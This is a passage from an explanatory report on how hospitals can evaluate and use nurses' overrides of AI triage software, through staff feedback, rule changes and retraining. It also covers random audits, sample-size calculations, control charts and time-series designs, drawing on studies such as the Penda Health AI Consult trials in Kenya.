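The studies differ in how they measured disparity as well as in their settings. Albright compared people with similar risk scores and asked whom the judges treated more harshly. Cheng and colleagues compared the overall gap in workers' decisions with the gap the algorithm would have produced alone. Because the algorithm only gives scores, this second comparison depends on the cut-off the researchers assume for turning scores into decisions.

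A smaller gap also does not prove that overseers corrected unfair outputs. Suppose an algorithm would investigate 70% of one group and 50% of another, and workers reverse 27.5% of its decisions in each group at random. They would then investigate 59% of the first group and 50% of the second, so the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 9. Random reversals would also close many cases that needed investigation and open many that did not.

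The Allegheny workers were probably doing something better than reversing decisions at random. In interviews, they described looking at a family's whole situation and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. But we can't tell careful correction from random reversals by the fall in the gap alone.

Unequal override rates between groups are just as ambiguous. If an algorithm overstates the risk for one group, good overseers will lower that group's scores more often. If the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, the same pattern may mean that overseers are favouring one of them. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to compare the groups on both the detection rate and the share of correct outputs overridden.

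## Feeding overrides back to staff and to the model

Once a hospital has checked a sample of its overrides, it can tell the nurses how their decisions turned out, change one of the software's rules, or retrain the model. Any of these can also make later decisions worse.

### One override, three routes

The software put the woman with the aching jaw at level 4. The nurse moved her to level 2 because she was grey and sweating, and an hour later a physician confirmed a heart attack. The hospital can use that override in three ways.

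| | Report to the nurse | Changed rule or threshold | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | The override, her reason and the diagnosis | All similar cases, including those where nurses accepted level 4 | What the software knew at triage, with a label giving the right level |
| Who checks it | A senior nurse who does not manage her | Clinicians, with whoever maintains the software | A panel that sets the label, then engineers who test the new version |
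| What changes | Her later decisions | The output for every patient who fits the rule | Possibly the output for any patient |
| Rough time | Hours to weeks | Weeks | Months |

The checks should be stricter for rules than for reports to nurses, and strictest for retraining. A misleading report affects one nurse, who may discount it. A bad rule affects more patients, but anyone can read it and reverse it. Retraining can change the model's output even for patients without jaw or heart problems, and nobody can list all the changes by inspecting the model.

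One heart attack in a patient with a sore jaw is enough to justify a report to the nurse, but a new rule also requires knowing how many other patients with sore jaws only had toothache.

### Telling nurses how their decisions turned out

Nurses already get some feedback by accident. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes how UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts introduced KATE, a tool that suggests a triage level. In the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with KATE's assessment of how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The nurse decided that the assessment had been right, and according to Ken Shanahan, who directs emergency medicine there, the episode won staff over.

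Staff may learn too much from a single case, such as one patient's seizure, which is weak evidence about a tool. Nurses also tend to hear about the overrides that go badly. Nobody mentions a needless increase in priority when the patient does well, and when a nurse accepts a level that was too low, the patient may be on a ward before anyone notices. Staff who learn only from memorable failures of their own judgement will gradually come to accept every level the tool suggests. A fair report therefore draws on all four kinds of case: justified overrides, needless overrides, missed errors and correct acceptances.

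Shanahan also says triage accuracy rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. The article doesn't describe how the hospital measured accuracy and gives no figures on overrides.

Researchers have studied planned feedback of this kind for decades as "audit and feedback", in which someone measures a clinician's practice against a standard and gives the clinician the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review whose current version appeared in 2026, covers 292 randomised trials from searches up to June 2020. The median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement. A meta-analysis that gave larger trials more weight found an average improvement of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

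An improvement of that size could help or harm a triage desk. In Department B from the earlier comparison, nurses override 450 of the software's 1,000 errors and correct 400 of those. If feedback raised their detection rate by 6.2 points, they would override 62 more errors and correct about 55 of them. But if the feedback also made them slightly more suspicious of the software in general, and they overrode another 1% of its 9,000 correct outputs, they would introduce 90 new errors, and the hospital would end up with 35 more wrong decisions despite the higher detection rate.

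This problem arises less often in the trials that Cochrane reviewed. Most dealt with prescribing or ordering tests, and the researchers could say in advance what clinicians should do more of. A triage nurse needs to learn which outputs to doubt, so telling her to override more, or to override less, is bad advice.

Some kinds of feedback seem to work better than others. Cochrane links larger effects to:

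- data on the individual instead of the team
- comparison with top performers or a benchmark
- a local champion whom the recipient already knows
- discussion as well as written results
- practical help in using the feedback, and a specific plan for improvement.

Effects were also larger where performance started low. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. Most of these findings are associations, because they come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways. Some trials tested peer comparison directly, and their results support it.

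The review's finding on repeated feedback has reversed. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that an earlier version, with 140 trials and a median improvement of 4.3 points, linked repeated feedback to larger effects. The current version links it to smaller effects, which the reviewers did not expect. A hospital that wants to know whether monthly reports work better than a single report would do better to assign nurses to each at random than to rely on either version.

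A single triage nurse sees too few wrong AI outputs for a reliable estimate of how often she catches them. Going through a few cases with someone she trusts is more useful. Any individual scores should come from seeded cases, in which every nurse faces the same deliberately inserted errors. The reviewer should judge each case before looking up what happened to the patient, so that the nurse isn't blamed for a sound decision that turned out badly.

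Nurses may also want to know whether their overrides changed anything. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors' corrections updated the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before students saw any effect. A redesigned screen made the work more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between a correction and the system's later behaviour.

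Eight tutors are a small group, and a triage nurse at least sees her own patient move up the queue. The lecturer's caution was also sensible, given the problems with retraining discussed below. A hospital can be equally cautious and still tell each nurse what it did with her report, even when it decided to change nothing.

### Warnings at clinics in Nairobi

A large study in Kenya tested feedback from an AI to clinicians and measured whether the clinicians learned. It is only indirectly relevant to overrides.

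Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up signals a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

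*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the tool only logged the warnings it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

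| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it does not explain these results. OpenAI's involvement is a better reason for caution, because the company funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

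Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer warnings over time. At the start, the first check in at least one category came back red in 45% of their visits, but by the end this had fallen to 35%. For clinicians without the tool, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The same software logged both groups, so a change in its settings cannot easily explain the gap.

It is less clear what the clinicians learned. The software reads only the record and shows a red warning when vital signs are missing, so a clinician can avoid some warnings by entering the pulse sooner. Penda also coached its staff to fill in the record during the visit instead of afterwards. However, the first check on treatment also came back red less often, and better record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for that.

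Penda also gave clinicians feedback on how they responded to the warnings. It measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. In the first weeks the rate was 35–40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so the warnings had little effect. Penda then told each clinician their rate and how it compared with their colleagues', and respected peers gave weekly coaching. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse towards the end, so the feedback seems to have helped them least.

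Leaving a warning in red is close to an override, so Penda was rewarding its staff for overriding less. Korom and colleagues defend the measure by showing that visits left in red contained more errors. For diagnosis, physicians found an error in 46% of the visits left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. But they found no serious error in the diagnosis in just over half of the visits left in red. Some of those clinicians may have been right to ignore the warning, and they would have been ranked lower for it. The feedback also left out the errors in the green visits. A triage department that borrows this method should rank nurses by how often they respond correctly, using cases that a panel has judged.

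Fewer errors in the record have not yet produced a clear benefit for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, so it did not test the coaching.

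Neither study retrained the model on clinicians' overrides, and their main outcomes were clinical errors and failed treatment. They are at best indirect evidence on whether feedback from overrides reduces problematic decisions, such as giving similar cases different priority.

### Rewriting a rule or an alert

Penda also changed the tool after looking at how clinicians responded to it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little information to score. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often failed to act on correct advice.

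Timing was part of the problem. When Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically, it first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. A menu of override reasons is unlikely to include "I had already told the patient", so an engineer with only the override log might have tried to fix advice that was already good.

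Penda also relaxed the threshold for red warnings. In testing, gaps in patients' histories had triggered too many of them. Penda thought these warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed its clinicians' way of working too drastically. It kept the red warning for missing vital signs. In the first month of use, complaints from clinicians also helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not offer.

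These revisions took only weeks, because Penda could make many of them by editing the model's instructions and examples. Their effect is hard to isolate. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the main study period, compared with 4% in the first month, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Penda had also made the software faster and started coaching in the meantime. Relaxing a threshold also reduces the number of ignored warnings, whether or not care improves. To find out whether a revised rule helped, a hospital has to follow the patients who would have triggered the old one.

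Overrides are also hard to turn into a triage rule, because they show only the patients whom nurses picked out. Suppose nurses raised 40 patients with jaw pain from level 4 to level 2 last year, and a panel agrees with 30 of those decisions. A rule that puts everyone over 50 with jaw pain at level 2 would look less attractive once the hospital ran it on all of last year's level 4 patients, because it would also raise patients whom nurses had left at level 4.

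| | Patients raised to level 2 | Needed level 2 | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' overrides | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Rule: over 50 with jaw pain | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| Rule: over 50 with jaw pain and sweating | 45 | 40 | 5 |

The first rule finds 20 more urgent patients than the nurses did, but it needlessly raises the priority of 340 more, or 17 for each extra urgent patient found. The second rule finds more urgent patients than the nurses did and needlessly raises fewer, but it needs a new field for recording whether the patient is sweating. If past notes mention sweating mainly when a nurse overrode the software, even this test will make the second rule look better than it is. The hospital should collect the new field for a few weeks before it switches the rule on.

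### Turning overrides into training labels

Retraining a triage model on overrides usually involves these steps:

1. The hospital collects each case as the software saw it at triage, without test results that arrived later.
2. It attaches a label, which the model will treat as the right answer.
3. Engineers fit a new version of the model to the labelled cases, often together with the original training data.
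4. They test the new version on labelled cases that they kept out of the training.
5. The new version runs silently beside the old one for a while and then replaces it.

Most problems start at the second step. The easiest label to get is the final triage level, because it is already in the log. But using it means that needless overrides produce wrong labels, and any software errors that staff missed are labeled as correct.

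Departments A and B show how much this matters. Their software was equally good, but A's nurses made 1,200 overrides and B's made 600.

| Labels used for retraining | Wrong labels, Department A | Wrong labels, Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Final levels in all cases | 1,300 of 10,000 (13%) | 750 of 10,000 (7.5%) |
| Final levels in overridden cases only | 800 of 1,200 (67%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

In A, the software's outputs would make better labels than the nurses' final levels, since only 10% of the outputs are wrong. Training only on the overrides, as if they were a list of the software's mistakes, would be worse because two in three would be incorrect labels.

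The Kenyan trial suggests that example A is plausible. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from AI Consult and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. At most 195 of the other 716 responses could have followed the advice fully, so the panel rejected between 65% and 89% of the 805 responses that departed from it. These were not triage decisions, and a panel that reads the record may miss what the clinician saw. Still, a model trained with those responses as labels would have learned mostly from decisions that the experts rejected.

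Wrong labels do less damage if they are random, because with enough cases the model can average them out. Nurses' mistakes are often not random. If a few nurses tend to lower the priority of patients whose records label them frequent visitors, a model retrained on those decisions can learn to do the same on every shift, including those of nurses who never did.

Missed errors have a similar effect. Out of 100 patients whom the software wrongly puts at level 4, B's nurses override 45 and accept 55, so 55 of the labels are still level 4. If the software can't tell these patients apart, a model that learns the most common label will keep making the error. Retraining would correct it only if the nurses caught more than half of the cases. Retraining on final levels is therefore least likely to remove the errors that nurses find hardest to see.

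A correct label can also mislead the software, which has no field for what the nurse saw in the woman with the aching jaw. It receives only a pulse of 88, the words "nausea, sore jaw" and the label "level 2", so it will tend to rate everyone with those inputs as more urgent. Since the label is already correct, the remedy is to add an input for what the nurse saw.

Software companies face an easier version of this problem when they triage bug reports. Staff pass a misdirected report from one developer to another until it reaches someone who can fix the bug. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Triage in Software Engineering* that these reassignment records can improve later recommendations about who should get a report. The problem is easier there because a repair shows that the last assignment was at least workable, whereas a patient leaving the emergency department in good health does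 not show that the nurse chose the right level.

### When the model learns from its own errors

The damage can grow with each round of retraining. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. Their model predicts which patients will die. If clinicians believe a wrong prediction of death, they may stop trying to cure the patient and only relieve his pain. He then dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct.

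The simulation recorded each false alarm as a death with a probability that represented clinicians' trust in the model. About 10% of patients actually died. If a model raises false alarms for 20% of survivors, as the simulated model did at the start of one experiment, then among 1,000 patients there are 100 real deaths and 180 false alarms. If clinicians trust the model completely, the next version learns from 280 recorded deaths, nearly two-thirds of them false. That version predicts death more readily and so produces more false labels for the next update. The false alarm rate kept rising over 50 updates.

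The AUC, a common measure of quality, did not reveal the problem. It stayed almost level because it depends only on whether the model ranks patients in the right order. If the model's scores rise for everybody, the order barely changes, but more patients cross the alarm threshold. A hospital that checks only the AUC after each update could overlook a large increase in over-triage.

The fatal version of this loop does not carry over directly to triage, because nobody should withdraw treatment because of a triage level. The same arithmetic applies, however, if a hospital uses final levels as training labels. A wrong level that the nurse accepts becomes the label, just as a trusted false alarm did in the simulation, and "trust" is the share of wrong outputs she accepts. Human oversight can therefore protect the next version of the software as well as the current patient. Adam and colleagues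 found that sceptical clinicians greatly reduced the effect.

The way engineers update the model also matters. Refitting it to all the data gathered so far slowed the rise in false alarms, because the old, clean labels diluted the bad ones. Refitting it to only the past year's data was among the worst options, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had recommended this as a way to keep up with changes in its records. Regularly updated models did better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the new labels were clean, but worse when the model's errors had corrupted the labels.

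A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that end up as labels. The first set a stricter threshold so that the model raised half as many false alarms. The second kept the threshold and corrected a random half of them. Random correction preserved the model's performance better. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also reaches the errors the model is most confident about. This supports having a panel correct labels across the whole range of cases before any retraining.

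Both papers rely on simulations in which the model's errors spread by a simple rule. The simulations show how the errors can grow out of control, but they can't be used to estimate how fast that would happen in real triage.

### Patients whom treatment saved

A hospital might try to keep the model from copying nurses' mistakes by training it on outcome labels, which record whether each patient deteriorated. This works fairly well for under-triage, because a patient who waits too long often gets visibly worse, but it fails for patients whom the hospital treated in time.

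For example, the software might assign level 2 whenever it predicts more than a 15% chance of deterioration. Among patients with a certain kind of chest pain, 20% deteriorate if they wait, but only 5% do if they are treated at once. The software gives them level 2, the staff treat them promptly, and a year later the records show a risk of 5%. A model retrained on those records predicts a 5% risk for similar patients and sends them to the waiting room, where 20% deteriorate. Adding an equal number of older records, from patients who did wait, raises the estimate only to 12.5%, still below the cut-off.

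Overrides don't solve this and can even prolong it. Nurses who notice the change and move these patients back up to level 2 protect them, but the records will still show a 5% risk.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that if clinicians already act on a risk score, a replacement trained on the resulting data can give the wrong risks. Using one model can also distort the training data for a model that predicts something else. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a later model that predicts death will learn from misleading records even before anyone uses it.

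Here the effects of a true alarm make it look false, which is the reverse of the loop in the intensive care simulation, where the effects of a false alarm made it look correct. Adam and colleagues treat the two as separate problems that need different remedies, and a hospital could have both at once.

*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses the simple remedy of checking the model only on patients who received no preventive treatment. In triage, though, the patients who wait despite a high predicted risk are mostly those a nurse had some reason not to worry about, so they don't represent the rest well.

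Changing what counts as an urgent outcome helps more. If the label records whether the patient needed life-saving treatment, a man who had a blocked artery opened within the hour counts as urgent even though he went home well. This label is also imperfect, because a high triage level may prompt some treatment. The hospital should also store how long each patient waited, so that engineers can distinguish patients who stayed well despite a long wait from those who were treated quickly.

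For the harder cases, the hospital still needs a panel to judge the right level from what was known at triage. The panel can reuse the sample used to estimate Department B's detection rate, which includes every override and one in twenty accepted outputs. Each accepted case must then count twenty times in training, or the model will learn from data in which nurses appear to reject more than half of its outputs. About a thousand reviewed cases are too few to train most models from scratch, but they are enough to reveal large errors in the labels that are easier to collect and to compare a new version of the model with the old one.

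Engineers should make that comparison before the new version goes live, separately for under-triage, over-triage and each patient group that the hospital's ethical rules protect. A silent run will reveal a version that is already worse, but Adam and colleagues point out that it cannot reveal a feedback loop, because no clinician acts on the predictions during the run. The panel therefore has to continue reviewing new cases after the launch, and the hospital needs to keep the old version so that it can switch back.

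## Telling a real decline from an apparent one

Once a hospital has fed its overrides back to its nurses or its software, it will want to know whether problematic decisions, those that break its stated ethical rules, have become rarer. The easiest figure to watch is the number of problems in the incident log, which contains whatever a nurse, patient or manager noticed and reported. That figure depends on two things:

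logged problems = true problems × share noticed

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| True problems a month | 80 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 20% |
| Logged problems a month | 40 | 20 |

The log has halved, and a manager might announce that the feedback worked, although problems have risen by a quarter.

The share of problems noticed can easily change, because the people who notice them are often the nurses whose behaviour the feedback is meant to influence. A nurse whose manager has asked her to override less may also look less closely, and some nurses will get bored. Faas and colleagues found that tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant thought the work repetitive and brought it up less and less over the semester, but this decline was poor evidence that the assistant had improved.

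A successful programme can also look like a failure in the log. If training reduces actual problems from 80 to 60 and raises the share noticed from 50% to 80%, logged problems rise from 40 to 48.

### Auditing a random sample

To avoid mistaking an apparent decline for a real one, a hospital can have reviewers judge a random sample of all final triage decisions, whether or not anyone reported a problem. The sample has to include decisions where the nurse accepted the AI's output and those where the output took effect without anyone opening it. Reviewing only disagreements, as in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, would miss mistakes that the nurse and the AI both made.

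An audit could go like this:

1. An analyst draws the same number of decisions at random from the months before and after the feedback began.
2. The analyst removes the date, the nurse's code, the software version and the AI's triage level, then shuffles the two periods together.
3. Two reviewers separately apply the hospital's written rules to each case, and a third settles disagreements.
4. The analyst restores the dates and compares the share of problematic decisions in each period.

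Reviewers who know a case came after the feedback may expect better decisions and give the nurse the benefit of the doubt. They may also judge a nurse who overrode the software more leniently, since an override seems to show careful thought.

Case-by-case review does not suit every rule, so the analyst still has to compare groups to detect unequal priority and check the log for cases that nobody considered individually.

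If the hospital cannot wait to review both periods together, it can slip some cases from the first audit into the second. If the reviewers now find 12 problems in those cases, where they originally found 8, they may have become stricter.

Reviewers can also use the audit to estimate the share of problems noticed. If they checked a quarter of each month's decisions in the table above, they would expect to find about 20 problems in the first month and 25 in the second. About 10 of the first month's 20 would also be in the log, but only 5 of the second month's 25.

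### How many decisions to audit

Problematic decisions may be rare, so the sample has to be large. Let p₁ be the share of problematic decisions before the feedback and p₂ the share afterwards. The number of decisions needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a change when there was none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a change of the stated size. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 decisions per period. Reviewers would expect to find about 46 problems before the feedback and 23 after it. At five minutes a case, one reviewer would need about 190 hours per period.

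A hospital that audited only 500 decisions per period would detect the same fall about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant change would be very weak evidence that no fall had occurred.

Detecting a decline takes far fewer cases when the problem is more common. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites mistriage rates between 14.5% and 33%. Detecting a drop by half would take about 290 decisions per period at the lower rate and about 100 at the higher. But those rates include all triage-level mistakes, many of which break no ethical rule.

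The 2,300 figure is also probably too low. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of acceptable decisions as problematic, the measured rates become about 3% and 2%, and the audit needs roughly 3,900 decisions per period. Decisions by the same nurse also tend to be similar, so 46 decisions from each of 50 nurses provide less information than 2,300 unrelated ones. Even a correlation of 0.02 between decisions by the same nurse would nearly double the required number.

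### Declines that an audit can still misread

A random audit can show that problematic decisions really became rarer, because it doesn't rely on someone having noticed them. But the decline may have nothing to do with feedback.

The number of avoidable under-triage cases may fall because fewer severely ill patients arrived. If 200 high-risk patients come in January and 120 in June, and nurses avoidably under-triage 10% of them in both months, the number of cases falls from 20 to 12. Dividing by the number of high-risk patients corrects for this, provided that reviewers identify those patients by their condition on arrival. Identifying them by their final triage level would be unreliable, because the feedback may have changed how nurses assign it.

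A hospital may also change what it counts. It might at first count every patient triaged below the level they needed, and later count only those the error could have harmed. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that a stricter, harm-based definition may explain the lowest under-triage rate in their review, 2%. If a hospital has to change its definition, it should apply both definitions to cases from both periods.

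Chance produces another kind of false decline, called regression to the mean. A triage desk that averages 20 problems a month will have 30 or more in about 2% of months by chance. In a hospital group with 12 such desks, at least one will have a month that bad almost a quarter of the time. If managers then give that desk feedback, its problems will probably fall by about a third the next month, even if the feedback has no effect. A year of earlier data is therefore a better baseline than the bad month that prompted the feedback. Managers could also choose at random which of several bad desks receive feedback first.

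Sometimes the software changes at the same time as the training. A vendor might release a version that recognises heart attacks in women more reliably in the same week that nurses first discuss their overrides. If under-triage of women then falls, either change or both could be responsible. The study by Faas and colleagues had this problem because tutors received a redesigned screen and a revised AI assistant in the same week. Most of them felt more competent afterwards, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, a hospital can delay one of the changes by a few months, or run the old version in the background on new patients to see which errors it would have made.

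A problem can also become less common because another problem that nobody counts has replaced it. If a hospital counts unopened outputs, nurses may start opening every output and accepting it within two seconds. The count falls to zero, but patients get no more individual consideration than before. Nurses who hear a lot about under-triage may raise the priority of everyone with chest pain, which makes other patients wait longer. The audit should cover all of the hospital's rules, even if the feedback concerned only one, and reviewers need a category for problems that the rules did not anticipate.

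### Control charts

To see whether a change stands out from ordinary variation, a hospital can plot the audited problem rate every month on a control chart:

1. Calculate the average rate over a baseline period, preferably a year or more.
2. Draw an upper and a lower limit three standard errors from that average.
3. Plot each new month and look for a point outside the limits or a long run on one side of the average.
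4. Investigate what happened when the pattern changed.

The standard error is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n], where p is the baseline rate and n is the number of decisions audited that month. With a baseline rate of 2% and 400 decisions, it is 0.7 percentage points. The upper limit, three standard errors above the baseline, is therefore 4.1%. The lower limit would be slightly below zero, so even a month with no problems would fall inside the limits. At this baseline rate, the lower limit is above zero only when the hospital audits more than 441 decisions a month.

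Smaller audits can still show an improvement through a run of low months. *Diagnostic Stewardship to Optimize Blood Culture*, a study in a children's cardiac intensive care unit, used an 18-month baseline and counted eight consecutive points below the baseline average as a lasting change. If each month is equally likely to fall above or below the average, the chance that any particular eight months are all low is 1 in 256, but the chance of such a run somewhere in the study's 30 months of follow-up is about 5%.

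A control chart helps show when a change happened, but not why. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at Mayo Clinic, where 17 algorithms for medical images run more than 10,000 times a week in total. For four of them, radiologists can accept an output, send it for rework or reject it. One week, the number of these actions for an algorithm that measures body composition rose far above the chart's upper limit. The AI had not changed and radiologists had not found more errors; the team traced the spike to one new user, who wanted the results of a different algorithm and had responded to the body composition results by mistake.

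Mayo's charts also showed that weekly runs of two algorithms had dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. Reports of bad outputs would have dropped to zero too. The number of outputs therefore belongs on a chart next to the problem rate.

The mix of patients needs its own chart as well. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* covers 3,035 emergency department visits and a tool that predicts blood culture results. The tool's performance stayed within its limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital did not. An evaluator who plotted only performance would have missed the change in patients. If problematic decisions had become rarer over the same period, that change would have been an obvious explanation to check.

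### Interrupted time series

A problem rate that was already falling before the feedback began may continue to fall without it. An interrupted time series estimates the earlier trend, extends it past the launch and compares it with what happened:

problem rate = a + b × months since the start + c (after launch) + d × months since launch

Here a is the starting rate, b is the existing trend, c is any immediate jump at launch, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. For example, if the rate stood at 2% at launch and was falling by 0.1 percentage points a month, the old trend would bring it to 1.4% six months later, so a hospital that recorded 1.4% would have no evidence that feedback helped.

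*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* applied this method to the average cost of treating a patient at one hospital. Costs were falling by about €129 a quarter before the hospital introduced the AI. They dropped by a further €1,550 at launch, which was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the trend afterward did not change significantly.

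A simple before-and-after comparison could have shown a saving of the same size from the existing trend alone. If costs fall by €129 every quarter, the average for the three years after a launch will be about €1,550 below the average for the three years before it, even if the AI has no effect. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line also could not have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic, which then raised costs by about €5,128, more than three times the estimated effect of the AI.

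A comparison site helps because many of the same outside events affect it. In *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children*, Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025) studied outpatient departments at two hospitals in Kenya and two in Uganda. One hospital in each country introduced Smart Triage, which combines a nine-variable risk model with fixed danger signs to sort children into emergency, priority and non-urgent groups. Staff at those hospitals also received weekly reports on triage categories and treatment times. The researchers measured how long children waited for intravenous antimicrobials, which treat serious infections.

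| Kenya | Smart Triage hospital | Comparison hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Change during the baseline period | 57 minutes shorter | 133 minutes shorter |
| Wait at the start of implementation | 171 minutes | 239 minutes |
| Wait at the end of implementation | 73 minutes | 289 minutes |

The wait at the Smart Triage hospital jumped by 74 minutes just before implementation, then fell by 98 minutes during it. The wait must have been about 97 minutes at the end of the baseline period, so the lasting gain since then was about 24 minutes. At the other hospital, the wait rose by 50 minutes during implementation. Both hospitals had also been improving before the launch.

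The two trends differed by an estimated 3 minutes a week in favour of Smart Triage, but the confidence interval ran from 8 minutes in its favour to 2 minutes against. The difference in waits at the end was much clearer, at 216 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 262). This difference can be credited to Smart Triage only to the extent that the comparison hospital shows what would have happened without it. With only one hospital on each side, a strike or a drug shortage at either could explain much of the difference.

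In Uganda, the wait fell by 19 minutes, but the improvement did not last. The share of children admitted to the Smart Triage hospital fell from 23.2% at baseline to 15.2%. Staff may have become better at deciding who needed a bed, or the children may have been less ill. The study began in Uganda in April 2020, when a lockdown could have kept children with milder illnesses at home. Ansermino and colleagues advise caution about the admission figures, which were a secondary outcome.

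Adding a comparison can weaken a result. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of studies related to nursing, describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which mortality appeared to improve after a machine learning tool was introduced. When the researchers also accounted for changes in a control group, the estimate became imprecise and compatible with no effect. The review also describes a study by Cho and colleagues in which patients' falls dropped more sharply at first, but neither the later trend nor the number of injuries from falls improved. A hospital that stopped measuring after a month would have missed the lack of improvement in the later trend.

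### Staggered introduction

With several sites, a hospital group can start feedback at each of them on a different date, in random order. Every site begins without feedback and eventually receives it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice* followed such a schedule with six hospitals, which introduced an aid for patients after three, six or nine months. Applied to override feedback, it would look like this:

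| Sites | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback | Feedback |
| Group 2 | No feedback | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback |
| Group 3 | No feedback | No feedback | No feedback | Feedback |

Suppose the audited problem rate is 2% everywhere in the first three months. In the next three, it falls to 1.2% in Group 1, which receives feedback, and to 1.7% in the other groups, which don't. The rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with feedback and 0.3 without it, so the estimated effect of feedback is a reduction of 0.5 points. The later steps repeat the comparison with other sites and in other seasons, so a single local event is less likely to explain the result.

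Staggering also has practical advantages. *Decision Support Intervention and Anticoagulation for Emergency Department Atrial Fibrillation* reports a trial that ran from July 2021 to April 2023 in emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California. The researchers staggered the rollout partly because training staff a few sites at a time was easier, and partly because every department would receive an intervention they expected to be an improvement.

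Researchers are also using the design to test AI. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial at four South Korean hospitals, which recruited patients from April 2025 to March 2026. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned trial in Brazil in which whole cities switch from standard physician interpretation to interpretation with AI.

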